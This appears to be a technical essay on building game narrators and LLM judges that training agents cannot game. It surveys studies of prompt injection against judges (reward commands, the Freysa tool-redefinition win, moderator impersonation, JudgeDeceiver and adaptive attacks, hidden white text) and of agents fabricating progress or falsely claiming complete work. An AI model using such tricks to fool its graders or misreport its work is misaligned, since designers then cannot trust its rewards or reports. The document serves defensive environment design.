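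Neither benchmark includes a player who tries to break the game world, but one built by Ma and colleagues does. They turned the plots of 100 films into games, each with a ledger of facts (about 17 at the start), a list of plot rules (about 12) and a sequence of expected events. A rule might require the hero to be captured before escaping. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a difficult player who makes accusations without evidence, tries to skip ahead or uses objects in absurd ways. After every reply from the narrator, an auditing model looked for contradictions of the ledger, broken plot rules and player actions the narrator had ignored. The game ended when a second check confirmed a violation, or after 100 turns.

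GPT-5.2 was the best of six narrators, but only 42% of its games were still going after 20 turns. Kimi K2.5's games lasted fewer than three turns on average. Contradicted facts were the most common failure, affecting 40% to 68% of games depending on the narrator. The auditing seems accurate enough to support these figures, since human experts disputed four of the 100 results they reviewed for GPT-4o-mini.

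The narrators contradicted the ledger even though each prompt contained the current version and an instruction not to accept facts or resources that the player had invented. This is strong evidence against relying on a well-informed narrator with a strict prompt. It is weaker evidence about asserted outcomes, because the adversarial player was instructed not to narrate results. Many of the contradictions also did not help the player. In a game based on *Alien*, for example, the narrator put the captain in a doorway when the ledger had him on the bridge.

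To see how much the player's hostility mattered, Ma and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini again with a cooperative player. The share of games that ended in a factual contradiction barely fell, which makes the adversary look almost harmless. But the cooperative games lasted twice as long, so the narrator had twice as many chances to slip. Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of turns gives a different picture:

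| GPT-4o-mini as narrator | Adversarial player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a game, in turns | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| Games with a factual contradiction | 60% | 56% |
| Factual contradictions per 100 turns | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Games with a broken plot rule | 26% | 9% |
| Broken plot rules per 100 turns | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The adversarial player roughly doubled the rate of factual contradictions per turn and increased the rate of broken plot rules sixfold. Ordinary forgetting explains a good part of the contradictions, but pressure from the player explains most of the broken rules. An agent in training would probably apply more pressure than this player did, since it would learn which moves work.

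A narrator can also avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. In the game based on *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 survived for 73 turns but reached only one of the 13 expected events. A human narrator facing the same kind of player reached all 13 in 19 turns without a contradiction. Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of games with broken plot rules from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player's actions from 13% to 38%. A designer who measures only consistency could end up with a narrator that blocks or ignores every agent's actions, including those of honest agents.

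### The vault, step by step

Suppose the records show that the vault is locked, the owner has the key, the gold is inside, and the character carries a lockpick and a lamp. The player writes "I open the vault and take the gold".

The rewriting call turns this into two attempts, opening the vault and then taking the gold, with the second depending on the first. Code finds that the vault is locked and that the character's bag contains the lockpick but no key, so the first attempt becomes an attempt to pick the lock. The designer has set the odds of success at 20%, which means rolling 17 or more on a 20-sided die. Code rolls an 8, so the vault stays locked and the second attempt is dropped. The narrator receives the result only at this point, with a request to describe a failed attempt to pick the lock. Before the player sees the description, a short check can confirm that it doesn't mention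 an open door.

The same steps deal with less direct claims:

| The player writes | Rewritten as | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "I open the vault and take the gold" | Attempts to open the vault, then to take the gold | A roll for the lock; the gold only if the vault opens |
| "I count my gold on the way home" | Attempts to take the gold from the vault | The locked door, which makes this impossible for now |
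| "The owner hands me the key" | Asks the owner for the key | A model playing the owner; code then moves the key |
| "I carry out my clever plan" | No attempt yet | The engine asks what the plan is |

In the invented example from the start, a bare assertion succeeded 30% of the time and an honest attempt 20%. Perfect rewriting would remove the difference, since both sentences would become the same attempt. But a rewriting model will sometimes miss an assertion. If it misses a share m of them, and the narrator still has the last word on those, an assertion is worth

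0.2(1 − m) + 0.3m = 0.2 + 0.1m

which is more than an honest attempt for any m above zero. At m = 0.1 the advantage is only one percentage point, but training can find it and then enlarge it. If the agent discovers a wording that the narrator accepts 80% of the time whenever it slips through, the assertion is worth 0.26.

Now suppose code unlocks the vault only if its own roll succeeds, and the score depends on the gold's location in the records. An assertion that the rewriting misses still has to win that roll, so it is worth at most 0.2, whatever the narrator writes. Rewriting makes the game fairer and the story more coherent, but the check in code removes the incentive to claim outcomes.

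Rewriting claimed outcomes as attempts does less to prevent favourable framing. "I pick the lock with the sure touch of thirty years' practice" is already an attempt, and a faithful rewrite may keep the thirty years. The designer could reduce every action to a few fixed fields, such as the verb, the target and the tool. That would remove the favourable framing, but also the player's observation that the hinges are thin iron. As a compromise, the designer could pass the player's reasons separately to the step that sets the odds, under the same 15-point limit as before.

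### Claims about things nobody recorded

"I use the key I packed earlier" is harder to handle. The rewriting call produces "Player attempts to use a key on the vault", which is a valid attempt but still falsely assumes that the character has a key. The system can catch this only if its records list everything the character carries.

Intra doesn't record what the player is carrying. Bicking left inventory for a later version, and says it is difficult because real rooms are full of objects and a language model will supply any of them on request. Once a player can produce whatever she needs, no object is worth finding. PAYADOR's code treats anything outside the records as nonexistent. That stops a player from using a key she made up, but it also stops her from wiping off her fingerprints with a handkerchief that isn't in the records, which a human game master would allow.

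One way to decide whether the narrator can let a character have an object is to ask whether it would get the player past an obstacle. A handkerchief usually wouldn't, so the narrator can allow it. A key to the vault would, so it has to come from the records. Even an ordinary object has to come from the records if it would get the player past the obstacle, as a salt shaker would if the obstacle were a slug.

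For objects in between, such as a piece of wire that might work as a lockpick, the engine can treat the claim as a search. The attempt becomes "Player looks for a piece of wire", code rolls against odds the designer set, and the engine permanently records the result. Without a permanent result, the player could keep searching, and at a 5% chance per search would have a 64% chance of finding the wire within 20 tries.

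Much the same applies to claims about the past. "The guard owes me a favour" should reach the guard as something the player says, and the model playing the guard should have its own record of whom the guard owes. "I studied this kind of lock for years" should affect the odds only if the character's recorded history includes it.

A patient player can also introduce the key long before using it. On the first turn she writes that she pats the spare key in her boot. Nothing depends on it yet, so the narrator adds a line about cold metal against her ankle. Ten turns later the key is part of the story, in the narrator's own words, and an archivist like ChatRPG's might have added it to the records. Two rules that Ma and colleagues wrote for their ledger help with this. A character's statement doesn't become a fact just because the character said it, and something in progress doesn't count as finished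 until the text clearly shows that it is. The first rule wouldn't apply to the line about cold metal, though, because the narrator asserts it. It is safer to treat everything the narrator adds as scenery, which no one can use as a tool until code has created it as an object.

Sometimes the unrecorded detail comes from the designer. In the turtle game, the garden lay behind a locked door, and players were supposed to use a key or a hammer. One player noticed that the kitchen description mentioned a window, and climbed through it. Góngora and colleagues rightly count this as creative play, since the window was in the description. But the designers had put it there without deciding whether it opened. Before training begins, someone should read every description in the environment for possible routes like this one and record whether each is usable.

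## Keeping a player's text from instructing the adjudicator

A player at the vault might write "I try the lock" and add a note asking the narrator to rule in her favour. Rewriting claimed outcomes as attempts doesn't help, because she has already described her action as an attempt. The note is an embedded instruction, which can influence a judge as well as a narrator.

### Why a model obeys the text it assesses

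A language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt injection, write the model's response as

R = g(I ⊕ C)

where I is the designer's instruction, C is the material, g is the model and ⊕ joins the two texts end to end. The role labels in a chat format are tokens too, and only training teaches a model how much weight to give them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) notes that models treat all instructions as equally privileged unless developers train them on an explicit ranking.

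An adjudicator has to read the player's text, which often contains commands even when the player is honest. A player's burglar may order a guard to step aside, or a submitted program may include comments with instructions for the next programmer. The model has to work out from context which commands are addressed to it.

A note also costs the agent very little. An asserted outcome takes the place of an honest attempt, but a note can accompany one. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and the note turns a failure into a success with probability q, the two together are worth

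p + (1 − p)q

which is more than p for any q above zero. At the vault, where p is 0.2, a note that works one time in ten raises the expected score to 0.28.

Training can reinforce such a note only if the agent sometimes writes one, but the agent needn't do so often. In the set-up of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), if a judge accepts a certain kind of string about 10% of the time and the agent uses that kind in about 4% of its answers, the agent gets about one undeserved reward per training step. Over 300 steps that makes about 300 rewards, roughly the number at which training had exploited a deliberately weakened judge in the same study. Anyone about to train against a judge can copy the study's check of trying suspect strings on the judge beforehand, in the exact configuration that will later supply the reward.

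### Plain commands

The simplest embedded instruction tells the adjudicator to award full marks. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test that added one such sentence to the end of each essay. The grading prompt had no protection against embedded instructions, and scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points.

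Recent judges can resist injected text much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) planted a fake evaluator's note in the responses under assessment. Judges that generate text often became more accurate. Haiku's accuracy, for example, rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it counted the note against the response that contained it. The study also tested decision models, a faster alternative to these judges. The note reversed at most 4.7% of the verdicts from five of them, but 23.3% from Jev 1.14 and 49.0% from Mercury-Decide. A designer who switches to a faster judge to save money should therefore repeat the injection tests.

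### Text that poses as the system or the moderator

Other instructions are written as if they came from someone with authority. Several appeared at a Werewolf tournament in San Francisco in October 2024. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the secret wolves among them, and a moderator runs the game. The tournament's *Rules for Agents* allowed an agent to impersonate the moderator when addressing other players, but not to hack the moderator.

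According to the organisers, Nadkarni, Jiang and colleagues, one agent posed as the moderator and announced a points system that rewarded wolves for confessing. Another announced new rules that required villagers to reveal their roles. A third pretended that the game had ended and a new one had begun. These messages targeted other players, so they don't show that anyone fooled the adjudicator. The organisers removed these agents before collecting games as training data. That was sensible, because a model trained on the winners' transcripts could otherwise learn these tricks.

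In the Freysa contest a month later, a similar trick worked on a model that did control the outcome. As Willison (2024) describes in *0xfreysa/agent*, people paid to send messages to a language model that guarded a pot of money and had a tool for releasing it. The price per message eventually rose to $444.36. The model's instructions and the source code were public. After 482 messages from 195 people, somebody won about $45,000.

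According to Willison's reconstruction from the site's log, the winning player pretended that the session had ended and an administrator's session had begun. The player then redefined the tools, describing the one for releasing money as the one for accepting donations, and offered a donation. The model called that tool. Under the new definitions the call looked like a way to protect the money, so the player did not need to ask the model to abandon its rule against paying out.

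One success in 482 messages is a low rate, but an agent in training makes many attempts. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, and training would then make similar messages more common.

### Wording found by search

Attackers can also search for effective wording automatically. Raina et al. (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that raise the score of any text they are attached to. The phrases also worked on judges not used in the search, and could give a text the maximum score regardless of its quality. Judges that gave absolute scores were much more vulnerable than judges that compared two texts.

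Comparison is vulnerable to a stronger search. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack on judges that pick the best of several answers. The attacker controls one answer and can't see the others, so the method generates substitutes for them. It then adjusts a sequence of tokens in the attacker's answer to make the judge choose that answer wherever it appears in the list, and to keep the sequence natural enough to escape detection. The method follows gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the judge's output, so it needs access to a model's internals.

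*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey that screened 863 works and kept 45, reports JudgeDeceiver's results. Its average success rates against four open models were between 89% and 99%, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten attack. Text optimised on the small model Llama 3 8B also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, so keeping a judge's internals secret gave little protection. All of these judges are now old, and the result matters mainly because it showed how much search can improve on a handwritten attack.

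A later attack needs only the judge's answers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes an adaptive attack that breeds prompts. It starts with 50 candidates, keeps those that move the judge's score while still resembling the original text, and recombines and rewords them for 20 generations. That takes 1,000 queries to the judge, fewer than many training runs make. The thesis dates from October 2026, but its experiments with judges first appeared in April 2025 and used models that were already ageing. These were the success rates:

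| Judge | Plain command | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) counts an attack as a success if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. It also reports changed verdicts separately. On the smaller Gemma model, the adaptive attack changed the verdict 35.6% of the time, about half its success rate under the broader definition. The lower figure is more relevant for an environment that scores runs as pass or fail.

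The paper also separates attacks placed in the submitted text from attacks on the judge's own prompt. Averaged over all models and tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded 53.2% of the time in submitted text and 68.5% in the prompt. An agent normally controls only its submission, but it also controls part of the judge's prompt if the environment builds that prompt from files the agent can edit.

### Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

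A defence that stops a known attack text may fail once the attacker adapts to it. Geng and colleagues tested eight defences against a fixed attack and an adaptive one, using 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacker tried to get something extra into the answer, such as an advertisement, a phishing link or a false error message. The fixed attack combined several well-known tricks. In the adaptive attack, a second model rewrote the injected text in ten styles and revised it after each failure, making it subtler if the defence had caught it and more forceful if the target model had ignored it.

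| Defence | Method | Task performance without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Cleans the text | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Cleans the text | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Cleans the text | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | Detects and blocks | 55% | 12% | 45% |
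| PromptGuard | Detects and blocks | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Detects and blocks | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| AttentionTracker | Detects and blocks | 15% | 0% | 1% |

None of these tasks involved judging, and the default target was a small model, Qwen3-4B, so the percentages won't carry over directly to an adjudicator. The gap between the last two columns is still a reason for caution, because PISanitizer stops the fixed attack nearly every time without reducing task performance but usually fails against the adaptive attack. The only defence that reliably stopped the adaptive attack also severely reduced task performance.

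### Marking the player's text as data

The easiest defence is to put the player's text between markers and tell the adjudicator not to obey anything inside them. The exam study recommends this for essays. Prompt design can matter a great deal. Al Masoud and colleagues describe RobustJudge, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, in which changing only the prompt template shifted judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

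But players can forge markers. The Freysa winner invented a boundary between sessions, and Berlaimont and colleagues included a forged verdict field among their attacks. Code can generate a random marker for each call and remove anything resembling one from the player's text. It should also take the verdict only from a designated field of the judge's output. If the code searches the whole output for a phrase, it could pass the run by accident when the judge quotes a planted verdict while rejecting it.

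Marking the player's text handles crude forgeries and adds almost no overhead. But it still relies on the model to comply, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that overrides the marking.

### Rewriting the text before the ruling

A rewriting step like the one in Intra can drop the note along with any claimed outcome. The rewriting model also reads the note, so the designer should restrict what that model can output. If it can return only a verb, a target and a tool from fixed lists, the note can at worst produce a false action, such as unlocking the vault with a key the character doesn't have, which code then detects.

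That restriction is practical for a narrator, but a judge assessing an essay has to read the essay itself. A freer rewrite can still contain the instruction, and the adaptive attack got past the three cleaning methods in the table between 58% and 92% of the time. In the RobustJudge tests, breaking the text into different tokens before the judge read it was one of the two most effective defences. This disrupts wording that depends on exact tokens, but it also made the judges worse at assessing honest text.

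Several Werewolf teams rewrote or discarded incoming messages. The winners, who posted *Team 6 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, kept only information relevant to the game. They also replaced players' names with single letters, so that a hijacked agent would leak meaningless codes. *AGI-thon Werewolf Agent Team 5 Implementation* describes a stricter approach, in which the agent read only the moderator's messages when it was a wolf. This prevented other players from giving it orders, but it also couldn't hear who suspected it.

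### Removing hidden text

Some instructions to a language model are hidden from human readers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints contained instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable assessments, hidden in white or tiny type. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, responded by classing hidden prompts meant to win a good review as scientific misconduct.

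*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested whether instructions added to papers sway language-model reviewers, using submissions to three past machine-learning conferences. For papers that had originally scored poorly, the instructions substantially raised several models' scores and softened their criticism. GPT-5.4 was much more resistant. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, the instruction's wording mattered most, but its position in the paper also had an effect.

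The hidden text works because software extracts it from the file along with the visible text. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDF files containing simple sums and an instruction in white text to give a particular answer. GPT-4o, for example, marked 1 + 2 = 3 as false when instructed to in white text. When the researchers showed the models screenshots of two of the files, none could see the white text. A judge that reads an image of the page therefore sees roughly what a person would.

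*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure for grant applications. Software extracts the visible text and removes invisible characters, comments and metadata. It records anything suspicious in a report and keeps digital fingerprints of the original and cleaned versions, and a human panel makes the funding decision. The design has no test results yet, but the logging is worth copying because a designer should know if an agent starts putting invisible characters into its submissions.

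An agent can hide instructions to the judge in a web page's source, a file's metadata or a code comment. Removing all text from these places could delete honest work, such as comments that a judge may need to assess code. And an agent that learns that hidden text is removed can write its instructions in plain view, so removal is useful mainly when a person will also read the submission.

### Models trained to rank their sources

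Developers can train a model to give the designer's instructions priority over instructions inside the material. SecAlign++, which uses this kind of training, resisted the adaptive attack better than any other defence that left the model useful. The attack still succeeded 21% of the time, and average task performance fell from 74% to 58%.

Commercial models with similar training vary widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Geng and colleagues inserted a task into the text without any tricks, and GPT-5 carried it out 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31%. These rates look inconsistent with the steady judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. The difference may be partly because those judges were newer, and partly because adding an advertisement to an answer departs less from the task than reversing a verdict does. Either way, a designer shouldn't rely on a general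 injection benchmark to choose a judge.

Ranking the sources of instructions also helps only when the injected text contains an instruction. Geng and colleagues also tested injected text that contained only false information relevant to the question. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. SecAlign++ reduced this only to 58%, and two of the three cleaning methods made almost no difference. A judge always faces this problem, because a false report that the task succeeded is the same kind of text as a true one.

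### Detectors and committees

A detector looks for embedded instructions and rejects the text if it finds one. Maloyan and Namiot built three such detectors. The first measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts each stretch of text, and flags passages where it is unusually low or high. The second searches for familiar phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. The third is a small model trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts. They also tried having judges from different model families decide by majority vote.

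| Defence | Reported figure for the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| Phrase filter | 63.7% |
| Trained classifier | 67.5% |
| All three detectors | 42.1% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan's thesis presents all of these figures as rates of successful attack, which makes the committees look far better than the detectors. But the original paper defines the detector figures as the share of attacks that escaped detection. That definition makes more sense, because the adaptive attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on average across the five judges without any defence, so the thesis's reading would mean that two of the detectors made attacks more likely to succeed. If attacks that escape all three detectors then succeed at the usual rate, about 25% succeed overall. The committee of seven still does better,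 but its lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 5, and it needs seven times as many model calls.

Detectors become more valuable if getting caught costs the agent its honest reward too. Suppose the environment gives zero to any run with a detected instruction, and the detector catches a share d of them. An honest attempt with a note attached is then worth

(1 − d)(p + (1 − p)q)

At the vault, with one average judge from these experiments and all three detectors, that comes to 0.28, still more than the 0.2 for an honest attempt alone. With the committee of seven and the same detectors, it falls to 0.15, so the player does better without the note. The calculation is rough because it assumes the detectors miss effective and ineffective notes equally often, but it suggests that two imperfect defences can together remove the incentive to add a note when neither would alone.

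A phrase filter could flag honest play. For example, a player might tell the guard to forget his orders and open the door, which is ordinary persuasion in the game. Voiding that run would punish the agent for playing well, so the designer should measure how often the filter flags honest play before attaching a penalty.

Agents will also learn what the detector misses. One Werewolf team decided whether a message was hostile from its first 70 characters, then checked the first 150, so an attacker could start politely and put the hostile text later. Al Masoud and colleagues report that a more elaborate system, Alibaba's commercial judging service, resisted ordinary attacks, but optimised text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6. A length limit would be a simple protection against that particular attack. When a committee of judges supplies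 the training reward, the agent searches for wording that works on the whole committee, which is harder to find than wording that works on one judge, but not impossible.

### Limiting what a ruling can trigger

Every defence so far tries to stop the model from obeying the player's text, but the designer can also limit the damage if it does obey. In Freysa, a single call by the persuaded model released the whole prize, and no code checked whether the payment was justified.

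Maloyan tested limits of this kind on agents that use outside tools. One mechanism lets an agent call only tools on a list fixed for the session and attaches a cryptographic signature to each call, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Another runs any code the agent writes in isolation. With these and related defences, the average attack success rate across 847 scenarios fell from 53.7% to 12.4%. An allowed tool can still do harm if an attacker persuades the model to use it at the wrong time, as in Freysa, so the system's code also needs to check the circumstances of the call.

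For a narrator, the checks in code that stop a false claim from changing the vault's records also stop an embedded instruction from changing them. Better wording doesn't help the agent, because the code never reads the note. As before, the designer has to write the checks, and they will sometimes block a legitimate action.

A judge's ruling is itself the reward, so there is less to restrict. Code can still require a submitted program to pass its tests before the judge's opinion counts, reject scores outside the allowed range, and hold a run for human review when the committee is closely divided. A player's well-placed note can still influence any part of the score that the judge decides.

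## Judging a finished run when the agent describes its own progress

An agent that books hotels can tell its judge that it chose the right dates when it didn't. Defences against embedded instructions won't catch this false claim, because it contains no order, forged marker or hidden text. The judge has to check the claim against the rest of the run.

### What the judge sees

A judge of a finished run usually receives the whole trajectory. For agents that use websites, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) writes it as

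T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K))

where o is what the agent observed at a step (normally a screenshot), c is its written reasoning and a is its action, such as a click. The judge reads all this alongside the task and answers "success" or "failure". The observations come from the website and the actions from a log, so the reasoning is the only part that the agent can word as it likes.

In one of the paper's tasks, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, with breakfast and dinner, but it clicked the wrong date, March 31. To catch the mistake, the judge has to compare one line of a 21-step log with the task or read a small date in a screenshot. The agent's reasoning, recorded beside the click, is much easier for the judge to use because it describes the step in the same terms as the task.

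Screenshots also leave a lot out. *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop software tasks, points out that a screenshot captures only one scroll position, while success in a spreadsheet may depend on a hidden formula. When the images don't show whether the agent succeeded, its own account is often the only evidence left.

### Rewriting the reasoning and nothing else

*Gaming the Judge* tested how much a judge relies on the agent's account of its progress. The researchers collected 800 runs on 659 web tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning at each step but left every observation and action unchanged, so failed runs were still failures. Nine models that can read images then judged the runs with the original and the rewritten reasoning.

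The rewriting followed five strategies. The last column applies each one to the wrong check-in date. The progress fabrication entry comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

| Strategy | Change to the reasoning | With the wrong check-in date |
|---|---|---|
| Competence boosting | Same content in a confident tone | The agent sounds sure about its dates |
| Reflective reasoning | Same content in a slow, careful tone | It deliberates at length before clicking |
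| Progress fabrication | Invents steps or results | It reports that it selected March 30 and the site confirmed it |
| Environment blaming | Invents obstacles | It blames a calendar that loaded badly |
| Task reinterpretation | Changes the goal slightly | It treats March 31 as a useful way to compare prices |

Of the five kinds of rewrite, competence boosting and reflective reasoning change only the style, while the other three add misleading content. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally judged the Beppu run a failure because of the date. After the rewrite, it judged the run a success and stated that the agent had applied the required filters correctly.

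The paper measures the damage in two ways. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly failed runs that a judge marks as successes, and the first measure is how much it rises:

ΔFPR = FPR(rewritten) − FPR(original)

The second is the judgment flip rate, the probability that a judge passes a run after the rewrite, given that it correctly failed the original:

JFR = P( J(rewritten) = success | J(original) = failure )

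GPT-4o's results under progress fabrication show how the rise in false positive rate relates to the flip rate. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. GPT-4o passed 105 of these with the original reasoning and about 203 with the fabricated progress, so its false positive rate rose by 27.3 points, from 29.2% to about 56.5%. Its flip rate was 41.8%, which means it passed about 107 of the 255 failures it had caught at first. The net rise was about 98 because a few verdicts changed from pass to fail.

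The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is relative to the starting rate. Relative figures can make a good judge look bad when its starting rate is low. For example, o4-mini's rate more than doubled, but that was a rise of 7.5 points from 6.4%.

Progress fabrication raised false positive rates the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Competence boosting added 5 to 10 points without any new claims, and reflective reasoning had the least effect. Poor image understanding explains only part of this, because fabricated progress still added 17.5 points to GPT-4o's false positive rate when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions.

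Some judges seem to have reinterpreted the task. One agent had to list cruises through the Suez Canal and found none on the site it was searching. Gemini accepted the absence of results as a valid answer when the agent's reasoning was rewritten as a thorough review. Another agent had to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a San Francisco district. It instead found the sale of an office complex and asked whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4 passed it when the reasoning sounded confident and analytical.

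GPT-5 supplied the labels treated as correct for 500 of the runs, and one person checked its labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. Scores for two other models in the same check imply that those 50 tasks included only two or four successes. The check therefore gives reasonable support for the failure labels, on which the false positive rates depend, but very little for the success labels.

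In a separate case study, the researchers ran two live agents on 50 web tasks. Both used the same model, but one was told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were about the same. The confident agent's judged success rate was 19.6 points above its true rate with GLM-4.1V as the judge, and 22.9 points above with GPT-4o. Some of that excess would probably have appeared with plain wording too, since both judges passed around 30% of failed runs in the main experiment before any rewriting.

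### Misleading accounts without a rewriter

The researchers imposed the wording in both experiments, so neither shows that an agent would learn to use it in training. But agents already give misleading accounts of their work without anyone asking them to, and training against a judge can teach a model the related habit of praising its own written answers.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, each small enough to fit in the model's input. The prompts didn't encourage cheating. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that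 had opened every file.

Those were final reports, which a judge could check by counting the files in the log. Customer-service runs are harder to judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 1,730 failed runs from eight model families. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent ended by saying it had done the job, for example that it had issued a refund when the database contained none. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result, the share was 3%. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when someone can check, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

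Advani then asked five models to tell the false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to consider a task complete, whether or not it was.

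A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It takes little compute, so it is useful for choosing which runs a person should check. But it would make a poor training reward, because an agent could probably learn to avoid the telltale words.

### Stricter judges miss real successes

The cheapest defence is a warning. *Gaming the Judge* tried a prompt telling the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the reasoning blindly. These were the effects under progress fabrication:

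| Judge | FPR with original reasoning and no warning | Points added by fabrication | Points added with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped least where the judge was most easily misled. The table also suggests that, when choosing a judge, its false positive rate on ordinary runs is a better indicator of how easily it can be misled than its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy. The first three models have almost the same F1 score on the original runs (0.85 to 0.87), but GPT-4o, which had a high false positive rate, was far easier to mislead.

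The researchers also tried a rubric method in which the judge first lists the key points the agent had to achieve. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning.

More computing power helped a little. One approach was to sample many verdicts from the same judge and take the majority, but voting can't remove the judge's tendency to believe the agent, because every sample shares it. Under progress fabrication, going from 4 verdicts to 32 reduced the increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate from 93% to 84%. The paper labels these figures as absolute changes, but they match only its relative ones. On that reading, the false positive rate still rose from 29% to about 54%, despite eight times the computation.

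Longer reasoning reduced the increase more. When Claude Sonnet 4 could use 8,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,000, the increase fell from 36% to 22%. Against competence boosting, it fell from 23% to 12%, and allowing more than 8,000 tokens didn't help further.

These defences also made judges reject more honest work. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, cut the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but recall, the share of real successes that a judge recognises, fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such defences mostly make a judge stricter rather than better at telling real progress from fake.

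Whether strictness is worth the price depends on how often the agent succeeds. A comparison by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, provides realistic error rates. They built a judge named the Universal Verifier and compared it with an older one, WebVoyager's, on 140 runs that people had labelled. Suppose an agent early in training makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100. At those error rates, the judges would pass:

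| Judge | Real successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 76 | 405 |
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-5.2 | 56 | 90 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 68 | 9 |

With the first judge, the agent would be rewarded for failures more than five times as often as for successes. The Universal Verifier would miss eight more real successes but avoid rewarding nearly 400 failures, which is well worth it. On a second set of runs, however, its false positive rate was 8% instead of 1%, and at that rate it would pass 72 failures and 69 real successes.

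Switching the old judge to a stronger model mostly made it stricter. The Universal Verifier did better on both counts with that same model, so its design must have helped. It writes its rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to choose criteria that suit what the agent did. This should make it harder for an agent to succeed by reinterpreting the task, since the criteria are fixed before the verifier sees the agent's version of the goal. The verifier then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without them, to expose claims that the images don't support. If a claim conflicts with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence.

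The runs came from an ordinary web agent, so these error rates may not hold for one that has learned to mislead its judge.

### Withholding the reasoning

An agent can't use its reasoning to persuade a judge that never sees it. *Gaming the Judge* tested hiding the original, honest reasoning and found that recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed, fell for every judge reported, by about 13 points for o4-mini. Precision, the share of passed runs that were successful, barely changed. The judges probably failed some good runs because they couldn't follow them, since a click on a numbered button means little without an explanation.

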